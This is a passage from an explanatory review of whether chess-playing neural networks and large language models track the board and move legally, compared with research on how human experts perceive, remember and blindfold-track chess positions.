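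But soundness is a very strict standard, because one illegal reply in one strange game disproves it. No human player would meet it, and a network can fail it and still track the board well enough to be useful. Even after 60 random opening moves, the Lichess network finished half its games against the random opponent without making an illegal move. If it had been continuing familiar sequences with no information about the board, it would probably have failed within a few moves. These results are strong evidence that the network lacks a complete and general set of rules, but they don't rule out a partial internal model.

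### What counts as breaking the rules

The opponents' success rates also count games that the network wrongly marks as over. For the network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest opponent caused an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. For the Lichess network, an opponent that played the network's own top-ranked moves caused an illegal move in 3.0% of games but a false ending in 21.2%.

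Some false endings by networks trained on human games may be imitations of resignations. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, by resignation, agreement or loss on time, usually just after someone has blundered. A false ending after a blunder may therefore be weak evidence about whether the network has the right board. Imitation can't explain all false endings, because networks trained on random games, which never end early, also made this error often.

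When the Lichess network played both sides from familiar openings, without any correction, 43% of its games ended in an error, slightly more than the 39% against the strongest opponent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because errors by White count only when the network plays both sides, but it suggests that much of the 39% comes from weaknesses that show up without an adversary. After random openings, the strongest opponent was far more effective than any of the others, so its search for weak spots clearly mattered there.

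Game length affects the results too. The training sets contained no game longer than 150 half-moves, and many networks became extremely unreliable as soon as a game passed that length. The Lichess network trained to spread its probability over the legal moves made 99.98% legal moves on test games, but it made illegal moves in 91% of its games against the random opponent. Those games lasted an average of 132 half-moves after the opening, close to the limit. Against the same opponent, the next-token version's games averaged only 50 half-moves, presumably because it played well enough to give checkmate. It made fewer errors partly because it won before reaching the lengths at which such networks fail.

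The rules of chess don't change after move 75, so a network that applied them to a stored position should not start failing there. Balogh and Jelasity take this failure as a sign that the networks don't hold the board in an abstract form that is independent of the game's length. A simpler explanation may be that these networks mark each token with its place in the sequence, and training didn't include the later places. Some of the LLaMA networks, which mark places in a different way, did make legal moves beyond the limit.

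### A board that the network can report but not use

Balogh and Jelasity give four pieces of evidence that the board state their probes decode from the last layer has little influence on the next move.

The first comes from a fifth opponent, which chose the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the network relied on that board, wrong readings should lead to illegal moves. The opponent made the probe less accurate, but in games from familiar openings it got the Lichess network to play an illegal move only 6% of the time, compared with 11% for an opponent that moved at random.

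They also checked whether the illegal moves that this opponent drew out would have been legal on the board that the probe read. For the Lichess network, only 19.3% would have been, and the other 81% were illegal on that board too. The paper's main text describes these percentages the other way round, but its conclusion makes sense only on this reading. The results were less clear for the networks trained on little data. In one of them, 57.5% of the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board, as one would expect if a wrong board had caused them.

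The third piece of evidence is a comparison between the gradient for predicting the next token and the gradient for reading the board. A gradient is the direction of change in a network's activity that reduces a particular error fastest. If the two tasks used the same information in the same way, their gradients should have been partly aligned. They were almost perpendicular in every network, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means exactly perpendicular. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default, so the two tasks look unrelated at this layer.

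The fourth is perhaps the most informative. Training the Lichess network and its probe together raised the probe's accuracy on the pieces from 91.8% to 99.99%, so the last layer now encoded the board almost perfectly. But the network's legal-move rate on test games stayed about the same, at 99.83% compared with 99.85%, and the strongest opponent still succeeded in 35% of games from familiar openings and 80% after 60 random moves. A network can evidently learn to encode the board for a probe without using that encoding to choose legal moves.

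All four results are about the last layer. By that point, a network may already have used the board in its middle layers to compute scores for the next token, as Karvonen's results suggest. The extra training might then have added a separate copy of the board that had no effect on those scores. The four results show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee legal play, but they don't rule out an earlier representation that does affect the moves.

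The kinds of error fit these mixed results. Against the strongest opponent, a larger share of errors involved the network picking one of its own pieces and moving it illegally, or picking a piece that couldn't move at all. Such errors don't show whether the network had tracked the board incorrectly. The networks trained with next-token prediction on large sets of human or Stockfish games had the most trouble with pawn moves, while most of the others had the most trouble with the king.

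### Rebuilding the position after random moves

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* tests state tracking separately from move choice. Its networks only have to give the position, with all 75 labels correct. During training, they received the correct position after every move of nearly ten million human games. Chat models get far less direct training in state tracking.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet). A recurrent network has a fixed amount of memory that it updates with each move, much as a conventional chess program updates its board. A transformer can instead use all the earlier moves directly. The largest versions had six layers and between 35 and 43 million parameters.

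They tested each network on 10,000 human games, 10,000 random games played to the end, and the same random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The cut games matter because full random games last 328 half-moves on average, compared with 69 for the human games. This table gives the share of positions that the largest networks got entirely right. The last column leaves out the two move counters, which don't affect whether a move is legal.

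| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length | Full length, ignoring counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.10% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.64% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.01% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.43% |

All four networks were almost perfect on human games, with little difference between them. Memorised positions can't explain this, since accuracy stayed between 99.93% and 99.98% on positions that never occurred in the training games. But errors were much more common in random games of the same length. The transformer's error rate rose from 0.04% to 2.62%, and the share of games it followed without a mistake fell from 99.6% to 77%.

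Of the 20,480 possible move codes, only 1,968 occurred in the training games, and the same 1,968 occurred in the random ones, so unfamiliar notation does not explain the networks' trouble with the random games. Every move had appeared in training, and only the order and the positions in which the moves came caused difficulty. This supports Walker and Lyons's view that networks learn shortcuts that work for human games and don't carry over fully to other legal games.

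The results on full-length games look worse than they are because the scores include the counters. Gated DeltaNet scored lowest, at 61.19%, but it got both counters right in only 65.92% of positions. Without the counters, its score is 87.43%, the second highest. Human games last about 34 full moves on average, so the network's training data probably contained few examples of the high move numbers that random games reach.

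All four networks also became less accurate as the games went on. Mamba-3 got 88% of positions entirely right between half-moves 240 and 260, 46% between 320 and 340, and none between 500 and 520. Even in that last range, 97% of its individual labels were right, so each position had about two wrong labels on average.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

Small recurrent networks did clearly better than small transformers. With one layer and about 3 million parameters, the transformer got 27% of positions in human games right, while the recurrent networks got between 41% and 52%. With two layers and about 8 million parameters, the transformer got 74% and the recurrent networks got 97% to 99%. This is expected from the limit on depth discussed earlier, since a small transformer has only one or two layers in which to combine dozens of moves, while a recurrent network gets another update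 with every move.

With six layers, the transformer mostly caught up with SLiCE and beat it on the random games of human length, 97.38% to 96.60%. A recurrent design therefore doesn't guarantee better tracking, and it didn't prevent the collapse in very long games.

How a recurrent network updates its memory also matters. Walker and Lyons tested a simpler version of each network, with more restricted updates. On random games of human length, the full version of SLiCE was 5 to 22 percentage points better than the simpler version, depending on the number of layers. For Mamba, the gap was 3 to 13 points. The simpler version of SLiCE has fewer parameters, but this alone doesn't explain the gap, because the full version with four layers beat a larger, six-layer simpler version. For Gated DeltaNet, the full version was ahead by 1 point with one layer, 8 points with two and 2 points with four, but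 behind by 0.15 points with six.

### Strange positions with the board in view

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a network that receives the position in FEN, whereas the networks described so far had to infer it from the moves. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. They excluded every position that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, so that they could test the network on such positions.

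The network made no illegal moves in 2,000 ordinary positions. In puzzles that require a promoted piece, 99.6% of its moves were legal. The four illegal moves were all attempts to move a pinned piece, although the network handled 338 other positions with a pinned piece correctly. When the researchers gave White two to four rooks and up to 15 knights, 90.2% of the network's moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

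They also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game starts. Over whole games, 99.36% of the network's moves were legal, compared with 99.92% in standard chess. Its first move was legal in 96.45% of the 959 unfamiliar starting positions, which leaves about 34 illegal first moves. That first-move rate is lower than one might expect, since only pawns and knights can move at the start. The network may have sometimes played a standard opening move for a piece that was no longer on its usual square.

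Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network has learned rules that it can recombine in new situations, and that it captures more structure than mere pattern matching would. Their results are the best evidence to set against those of Balogh and Jelasity. However, their network could read the position, whereas Balogh and Jelasity's had to track it, so applying the rules may generalise better than tracking does. Mészáros and colleagues also chose their strange positions without looking for the network's weaknesses, and an opponent that searched for them might have found many more errors.

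The choice of training positions can greatly affect how often a network makes legal moves, even when it is shown the board. Tang trained the same 25-million-parameter network on two sets of positions and tested both versions on checkmate puzzles. The version trained on puzzles made legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the version trained on games between Stockfish and weakened copies of itself. Tang attributes the gap to the kind of position in each set. But the puzzle set was also about 244 times larger, with 13.3 million positions compared with 54,681, so the amount of data may explain much of the gap.

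### Large general models

All of these networks are small and know only chess, so their failures may not carry over to large general models. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general models directly, with 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- **Familiar:** positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
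- **Nearby:** positions reached by ten random moves from each side and absent from the database.
- **Strange:** both kings and up to ten random pieces per side, placed on random squares.

Each model received the position in FEN and had to recommend a move. The researchers tested three generations of OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every model's rate of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their most robust evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. Newer models did better, but they improved least in the unfamiliar positions. More reasoning also helped, although each extra token brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar positions.

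The same rules are harder to apply on a random board. Pieces scattered across open lines give check and create pins far more often than pieces in an opening do, so many moves that look normal are illegal. FEN is also harder to read when each rank mixes pieces and gaps, and models are known to misread it. Even a player who knew the rules perfectly but occasionally misread the position would make more illegal moves on such boards. Skilled human players also remember random positions much less well than real ones.

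The researchers also report that, without much reasoning, the models played no better in strange positions than a program that picks legal moves at random. But they penalized an illegal move as heavily as a loss by checkmate, and the random program never makes illegal moves. A model could therefore choose sensibly among the legal moves and still score no better than the random program because of its illegal ones.

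A model may also fail to detect that a position is impossible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested how models evaluate positions, gives an example with a white pawn on g1, a square no white pawn can reach. The prompt called for an error message if the position was illegal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position, but DeepSeek Chat evaluated it at 10,000 centipawns, the equivalent of a hundred extra pawns.

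The evidence is thinner for the strongest models of late 2026. Pleiss and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash only at their lowest reasoning settings, where models tend to make the most illegal moves, and the newest models came out after the tests. They also did not use Chess960 starting positions. These would be a useful next test because only the arrangement of the pieces is unfamiliar, and the position has none of the extra checks and pins that make a random board difficult for any player.

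## How skilled human players see and remember a position

People, like neural networks, have trouble with unfamiliar positions. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied what skilled players take in when they look at a board, and have found that skill depends heavily on familiar patterns. Human players are therefore a good test of whether relying on patterns rules out having a model of the board.

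### Grandmasters thinking aloud

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978, first published in Dutch in 1946), the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot describes experiments he began in 1938, when he was a student and an international chess player. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

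For one position, de Groot compared five grandmasters with five experts, who were strong players below master level. These are the averages:

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line calculated, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Total moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |

The grandmasters hardly looked further ahead than the experts, but they chose much better moves. On de Groot's scale for the quality of the chosen move, four grandmasters scored 9 and one scored 7, while every expert scored 5 or 6. He concluded that the grandmasters' main advantage came before any calculation, because they knew almost at once what kind of position it was and where to look for a good move.

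The comparison used only one position and five players in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in depth. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) repeated the study with 22 players and two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in the earlier studies. Otherwise the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

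### A few seconds with the board

If masters gain their advantage by recognising positions, that advantage should appear within seconds of seeing one. In 1944 de Groot tested this on four players: Euwe, de Groot himself, a former champion of the city of Utrecht, and a weaker club player. They saw positions from little-known master games, usually for two to ten seconds, and then reconstructed them from memory.

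Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the possible points, the Utrecht champion 68% and the club player 51%. The weaker players often had slightly more time to look, so the gap may have been larger with equal time.

The players saw one of the positions, which had 22 pieces, for five seconds. Euwe remembered every piece. He said that he always saw pieces "in complexes", such as the cramped group around Black's king. He worked out one piece by logic, since he remembered that something stood next to the king and that the king was completely shut in, so the piece had to be a knight.

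The Utrecht champion placed 17 pieces correctly but missed the main feature of the position. He thought that the two sides had equal material, when Black had two knights and a bishop against a single knight.

### How Chase and Simon identified chunks

De Groot's recall experiment left open whether masters simply have better memories. Chase and Simon (1973) tested this in *Perception in Chess* by adding random boards, made by scattering the pieces from real positions. A master, a Class A player (a strong club player) and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board.

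| Correct pieces on the first attempt | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-game positions, 24 to 26 pieces | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgame positions, 12 to 15 pieces | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Positions from a puzzle book | 81% | 49% | 33% |

Skill made no difference on the random boards. All three players placed fewer pieces correctly than the beginner had with real positions, so the master didn't have an exceptional memory for arrangements of pieces in general.

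He also did about as well on the five puzzle positions he didn't recognise (79% of pieces correct) as on the four he did (83%), so he wasn't just recalling games he had studied.

Knowing what positions usually look like helps. Chase and Simon cite de Groot's calculation that a person could place more than 44% of the pieces correctly just by setting up the average position from master games. That is higher than the Class A player's 34% on the middle-game positions. The master scored 62% on the same positions, so he must have taken in a good deal that was specific to each board.

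Short-term memory holds only about seven items, yet masters can remember twenty or more pieces. Chase and Simon explained this by proposing that masters remember chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player recognises and stores as one unit. For example, a castled king, its rook and the three pawns in front of the king take up one place in memory instead of five.

Chase and Simon first had the players copy positions that stayed in view, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. The players could look back at the original freely, and Chase and Simon assumed that they picked up one chunk per glance. When a player put down several pieces after one glance, the pauses between pieces were seldom longer than two seconds. When the player looked back before placing the next piece, the pause averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon therefore counted a pause of more than two seconds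 in the memory test as the start of a new chunk.

They then checked whether these chunks made sense as chess. Pieces that a player put down less than two seconds apart were often neighbours of the same colour, and one often defended the other. Such pairs were far more common than expected by chance. Pieces on either side of a longer pause were mostly no more closely related than pairs picked at random. The copying test gave very similar results, which supports the two-second rule.

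Chase and Simon identified 77 of the master's chunks, and 60 of them were ordinary patterns: pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. In the middle-game positions, his first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner.

The master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position, the Class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3, although all three should have recalled about the same number if short-term memory is the limit. Chase and Simon suggest that the master may have linked his chunks into larger structures, or filled in some pieces from general knowledge. With only one player at each level, they couldn't settle the matter.

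### Template theory

Later experiments raised more problems for the original theory. Gobet and Simon (2000), in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, point out that chess masters still remember a position fairly well after a distracting task and can recall several boards shown one after another. If masters held all their chunks in short-term memory, the distracting task or the second board should have pushed most of them out.

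Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, proposed that chunks a player meets very often grow into templates. A template is a larger stored pattern with a fixed core and slots that the player fills with details of the current position. Creating a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight to ten seconds, but filling a slot is much quicker, so a player can store a new position after a brief look.

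The Ruy Lopez position from the start, with a bishop on b5 and a knight on c6, can illustrate the steps with an invented template:

1. **Recognition.** The player looks at the board and recognises several chunks, such as White's castled king and the bishop facing the knight.
2. **Finding the template.** Together these chunks bring to mind a template for the Ruy Lopez. Its core contains the bishop on b5, the knight on c6 and the pawns on e4 and e5.
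3. **Filling the slots.** One slot is for Black's d-pawn, which may be on d7 or d6. The player sees that it is on d6.
4. **Retrieving typical moves.** The template is linked in memory to plans and moves that often work in such positions. The knight jump to d4 is one of them.
5. **Looking ahead.** The player imagines the move and examines the position that would result, which may bring further chunks to mind.

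The template brings the knight's jump to d4 to mind, but the pawn is on d6, so the knight is pinned. A player who skipped the third step, or assumed the pawn was on d7 as usual, could easily try the move.

*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* describes three ways templates could help a player look ahead. They let the player store information in long-term memory quickly. They also let the player search through types of position as well as individual moves. Finally, they make up for detail that fades from the "mind's eye", the mental picture in which a player imagines moves.

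### CHREST

Psychologists have turned these ideas into computer programs to compare the theory's predictions with what people do. The best known, CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures), is a model of memory designed to remember positions the way people do rather than to play well.

CHREST stores its chunks in a branching network of tests. Each test checks for a feature of the board, such as a white pawn on g2, and the program follows the branch that matches the result until it reaches a stored chunk. While learning, the program enlarges a chunk that fits the board or adds a new branch if none fits. In the recall test, it gets a short simulated look at a board, then reconstructs the position from the chunks and templates it has found.

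Gobet (1993), in *A computer model of chess memory*, used an early model of this kind to simulate three results from experiments with people:

- players recall real positions better than random ones
- they can recall several boards shown in quick succession
- they do worse when the researchers replace a position with its mirror image

Mirroring a position moves every piece to the mirror-image square on the other side of the board but keeps all the attacks and defences between pieces the same. A player who remembered only those relations should recall the mirrored position just as well. People recall it less well, so their chunks seem to record particular pieces on particular squares. The local rules that researchers found in Othello-GPT are also tied to particular squares, so this kind of knowledge is not unique to networks.

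CHREST also makes predictions about learning. Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions over fifteen sessions. Their recall and chunk size both increased along a power curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, as template theory had predicted.

The number of chunks a master knows is much less certain. Early estimates ranged from 50,000 to 100,000, and a later one was about 300,000. Nobody can count chunks directly, so these estimates depend on the models researchers use to infer them.

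### Random positions again

Stronger players remember random positions a little better than weaker players do, contrary to Chase and Simon's textbook finding that skill makes no difference on random boards. Gobet and Simon found this small advantage when they combined 13 studies in the 1990s, and their computer simulations had predicted it. Randomly placed pieces sometimes form a familiar group by chance, and stronger players notice this more often because they know more groups.

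Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, extended the analysis to other fields, including music, programming and sport. Experts recalled random material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and this recall was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For games, mainly chess, it was 0.42.

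The true correlation is probably lower, because small studies that find no effect often go unpublished. When Sala and Gobet corrected for this, their estimate fell to 0.29, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.41. A correlation of 0.29 means that expertise accounts for about 8% of the variation in recall (0.29 squared).

This small advantage is hard to explain if experts remember only large-scale features of a position, such as the opening it came from, because a random board has none. It is consistent with experts also remembering small groups of pieces. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes an argument by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang that strategic ideas also help experts remember real positions. For example, an expert may notice that a bishop is "bad" because its own pawns stand on squares of the same colour, a feature that two positions can share without looking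 alike.

Familiarity helps players solve problems as well as remember positions. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested experts who specialised in different openings. The players did better at both tasks when the positions came from their own openings. In these openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger, which is roughly 200 rating points. Even among experts with similar general skill, then, strength depends partly on which positions they know. Networks that do worse in unfamiliar positions share this weakness, although the human experts still knew how the pieces move when they made poorer decisions.

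### Seeing attacks and checks

A player has to notice checks and pins to avoid illegal moves. Eye-tracking studies suggest that skilled players see many such relations between pieces at a glance.

In one experiment from *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) showed people a board that kept alternating with a nearly identical one, in which a single piece had changed into another kind. They had to spot the changing piece, which requires no knowledge of chess. The researchers hid the pieces outside a circle around the spot where the person was looking, and adjusted the circle to find the smallest one that didn't slow the person down. This circle was much larger for experts than for intermediate players and novices on real positions, but the groups did not differ on random ones. Experts evidently take in more of the board at once only when the pieces form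 patterns they know.

In the second experiment, people saw a board of nine squares with a king and one or two possible attackers, and had to say whether the king was in check.

| | Experts | Intermediate players | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 0.86 s | 1.09 s | 1.21 s |
| Wrong answers | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Answered without moving their eyes | 15.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The experts were faster and more accurate, and they were much more likely to answer while still looking at the empty square in the middle. This suggests they saw how the pieces related to each other without examining each one in turn.

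A related experiment from the same year gives better evidence that experts process several relations in parallel. The board had 25 squares and two possible attackers, one of them coloured red. Players had to say whether the red piece gave check and ignore the other. Reingold and Sheridan (2023) explain in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* that knowing which piece mattered helped novices but not experts. When only the other piece gave check, experts found it hard to ignore. They seem to have registered both relations automatically, even when one of them made the task harder.

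This skill depends partly on how the pieces look. Reingold and Sheridan asked 18 experts and 24 novices to search six small boards for the one with a double check, where two pieces attack the king at once. Half the trials used ordinary chess symbols, and half used letters such as B for bishop.

| Average search time | Experts | Novices | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess symbols | 3.63 s | 4.93 s | 1.30 s |
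| Letters | 4.75 s | 5.54 s | 0.79 s |

Everyone was slower with letters, and the experts lost more than a third of their lead. The rules and the kind of positions were the same in both conditions, and everyone still answered more than 99% of the trials correctly. A change of notation can therefore slow down an expert who understands the position. Similarly, a language model that does worse with one way of writing the board than another doesn't necessarily lack knowledge of the rules.

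### Recognition and search

Researchers disagree about how much of a master's strength comes from recognising patterns and how much from search, which means working through possible moves and replies. One way to investigate this is to look at very fast games, which leave little time for search. If masters' strength comes mostly from recognition, they should still play well in these games.

In 2004, the psychologist Bruce Burns compared chess players' ordinary ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ordinary ratings, although players had less than 5% of the usual time. This suggests that fast processes such as recognition explain most differences in skill.

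However, five minutes allows some search. A player has an average of 7.5 seconds per move in a 40-move game, and one who knows the opening well can save most of the time for difficult positions. People who recognise patterns well may also search well, so blitz results could predict ratings even if search mattered a great deal.

*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) used games from an internet chess server and world championship matches, and reached a different conclusion. Differences in rating predicted results less well when players had less time. This suggests that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. But time pressure also causes careless errors and losses on the clock, which would make results harder to predict even if search were unimportant.

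Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a chess engine to find blunders by 23 grandmasters in slow and rapid games. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders in the rapid games, and worse ones, so extra thinking time helps even the best players.

These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Chase and Simon's theory always included search, which they thought was guided by recognised patterns that bring promising moves to mind. Chabris and Hearst also accept that both recognition and search matter, but doubt that anyone can yet say which matters more. A master who recognises good candidate moves can spend the available time checking them, whereas a weaker player may calculate just as far ahead but start with bad candidates. De Groot found the same pattern when he compared grandmasters with experts.

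### Patterns that need a position

In chess, a "pattern" can be a sequence of moves, such as a knight jumping to d4 after a bishop reaches b5, or an arrangement of pieces on the board, such as a castled king behind three pawns. A player could learn the first kind from move lists alone, but recognising the second requires at least a rough idea of what stands on the relevant squares.

Skilled players use both memorised sequences of moves and patterns on the board. They memorise openings, and can sometimes play a dozen moves with hardly any thought. The chunks and templates in these experiments are patterns on the board, and they are part of how a player represents the position. A player who recognises a chunk knows which pieces are where and often how they are related, so better patterns give the player a better model of the board.

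A model of the board must also change when the pieces move. De Groot's players updated theirs when they calculated lines of six or seven half-moves without touching a piece. After each imagined move, they had to judge what was possible in the new position before they could continue. Patterns could suggest moves at every step only because the players had a position in mind to apply them to.

Patterns can also lead a player to remember the wrong position. Chase and Simon noticed that their subjects usually began with the groups of pieces they remembered well, then worked out where the remaining pieces ought to be. The master did this more than the others, putting pieces on squares where they would be useful or where they often stand in real games. All three players made mistakes relatively often in this later part of the test.

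## How human players lose the position

A person at a chessboard can check where the pieces are at any time, but a blindfold player is only told the moves. A model shown the position is roughly like an ordinary player, while a model given only a move list is closer to a blindfold player.

Blindfold players are an imperfect comparison for language models, which receive the whole list of moves again each time they have to move. A blindfold player is told only the latest move and can't go back over the earlier ones, according to FIDE's *GM Timur Gareyev Breaks Guinness™ World Record*.

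### Following a dictated game

In 1991 the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma read out the moves of chess games, one every two seconds, and then asked his listeners where all the pieces stood. Some games were real, some consisted of random legal moves, and some consisted of random moves that could break the rules. The masters recalled this share of the pieces:

| Kind of game | After 15 moves | After 25 moves |
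|---|---|---|
| Real | almost all | close to 90% |
| Random, legal | almost all | 60% |
| Random, possibly illegal | under 20% | not given |

Novices did much worse than masters on the first two kinds of game, but only slightly worse on the third.

Saariluoma explains the difference by proposing that masters attach the moves to familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, an explanation that *The mind's eye in blindfold chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2005) largely adopts. Random legal moves break up the starting position slowly, so many familiar groups survive for a while, whereas random illegal moves soon leave hardly any. If masters instead kept a list of 64 squares in their heads and edited it after every move, they should have found all three kinds about equally easy, since each move takes a piece off one square and puts it on another.

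The largest of Walker and Lyons's networks got over 96% of positions entirely right in random games of ordinary length, far better than masters who had lost track of 40% of the pieces.

Campitelli and Gobet ran a harder version of the task with eight masters and eight Class A players. The players followed two games at once on a screen that showed only the current move, switching between games every ten half-moves. They rebuilt both positions at three points. Wrongly placed pieces averaged 1.7% of the position after 10 half-moves, 15.5% after 30 and 30.0% after 50. By then about 20 pieces were left, so roughly six were in the wrong place. Across all three points, the average was 6.0% for the masters and 25.5% for the Class A players.

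A second experiment examined the kinds of mistakes that somewhat stronger players made. Apart from omitting pieces, their most common mistake was putting a piece on a square where it had stood earlier in the same game. They mixed up the two games less often. Campitelli and Gobet take this as a sign that players keep a template for each game and sometimes fail to update it. A player with an outdated board in mind may well try to move a piece from a square it has already left, an error language models also make.

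### What disturbs the mental board

Saariluoma also gave his listeners a second task while he dictated the moves. A simple speaking task had little effect, but a visual task made them lose track of pieces, and so did one that demanded general attention. The second task had no effect when it came after the moves. The players seem to hold the position in a visual or spatial form while they update it, and to have stored it more securely by the end.

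Players remember the position in a fairly abstract form. In 1997 Saariluoma and Virpi Kalakoski showed players the moves with dots in place of the pieces, and this made little difference to the players' memory. It also didn't matter whether they heard or saw the moves. Swapping the two halves of the board made the task much harder, as one would expect if chunks are tied to particular squares.

Campitelli and Gobet tried to disturb players by filling the screen with pieces from outside the game. Pieces that stayed in place had no effect, even when they covered the middle of the board. When the irrelevant pieces changed during the game, the share of pieces that players placed correctly fell by about 15 to 17 percentage points.

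Some parts of the mental board are clearer than others. In the five experiments of Saariluoma and Kalakoski's *Apperception and imagery in blindfold chess* (1998), players recalled the areas that mattered for play much better than the rest. According to Campitelli and Gobet, this advantage disappeared when players had to count the pieces instead of looking for White's best move. *Blindfold Chess*, an article on memory techniques, adds that a player concentrates on only a small part of the board at a time. This saves effort but makes some illegal moves easier to miss. In the pinned knight example, a player thinking only about the centre could overlook both the bishop on b5 and the king on e8.

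### Grandmasters without sight of the board

Chabris and Hearst's study of grandmaster blunders also covered blindfold games. At a tournament in Monaco from 1993 to 1998, leading grandmasters played each other twice at about the same speed, once with the board in view and once without. Chabris and Hearst counted a move as a blunder if a chess engine scored it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's own choice. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) repeated the analysis with a stronger engine and added the tournaments from 2002 to 2007.

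| Analysis | Blunders per 1,000 moves, board in view | Blunders per 1,000 moves, blindfold | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst, 1993–98 | 6.85 | 7.63 | 11% |
| Jeremic and colleagues, 1993–98 | 7.21 | 9.02 | 25% |
| Jeremic and colleagues, 2002–07 | 5.84 | 8.42 | 44% |

The difference Chabris and Hearst found could have been due to chance. In the later tournaments the difference was clear, mainly because the grandmasters had improved at fast games with the board in view. Even so, they blundered on fewer than one move in a hundred when they couldn't see the pieces. They may have kept the rate this low partly by playing more cautiously. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet raises this possibility as an objection to comparing the two conditions.

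These figures count bad legal moves, so they don't measure how often the grandmasters attempted illegal ones. The players entered their moves on a computer that showed an empty board and rejected illegal moves, as The Independent's *Games* explained at the time. A rejected move would not appear in the game record. Some players did attempt illegal moves, since The Independent's *Chess*, a report on an early edition, mentions "even illegal moves" among the oversights. The blindfold games from 2002 to 2007 alone contain about 33,000 moves. If the organisers had kept a log of rejected attempts, it would give a legal-move rate for some of the best players in the world.

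### Losing one board out of 48

Playing many blindfold games at once puts much greater strain on memory. In December 2016 the grandmaster Timur Gareyev played 48 at once in Las Vegas over 19 hours, winning 35, drawing 7 and losing 6. His opponents varied in strength, and Knott, in *Timur Gareyev and Blindfold Chess* (2017), puts their average rating at no more than about 1474.

One of the six losses was to a player rated 632. Gareyev told Knott that he had trouble reconstructing the opening, partly because his inexperienced opponent's moves confused him. He announced several illegal moves and spent the whole game trying to work out where the pieces were. By the time he was clear about the position again, he was a piece down, and he resigned.

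Gareyev had explained after an earlier exhibition that he can anticipate a good player's likely moves, but an unusual move forces him to slow down and think about the whole board again. This would explain why such a weak opponent caused the trouble. Chess networks also have difficulty with strange games. Unlike many of them, Gareyev noticed that something was wrong and eventually recovered the position.

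In another loss, Gareyev pushed a pawn and allowed a check on e1 that would win his queen. His rook on a1 would have guarded e1, but his own bishop on c1 was in the way. Knott wonders whether Gareyev forgot the bishop, misheard the previous move, or had already decided on the pawn move and played it automatically. The push was legal, so a count of illegal moves would not include this error even if Gareyev had the wrong position in mind.

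Players can mishear moves in these events. The letters b and d sound alike, so a knight move from c3 to d5 can be heard as a move to b5. One opponent in Las Vegas thought that most of Gareyev's mistakes in other exhibitions came from misunderstood moves. Gareyev usually announces both squares, as in "Queen d1 to f3", and Knott notes that this helps prevent errors because a legal move must connect the two. If the move is impossible on the listener's mental board, either the listener misheard it or that board is wrong.

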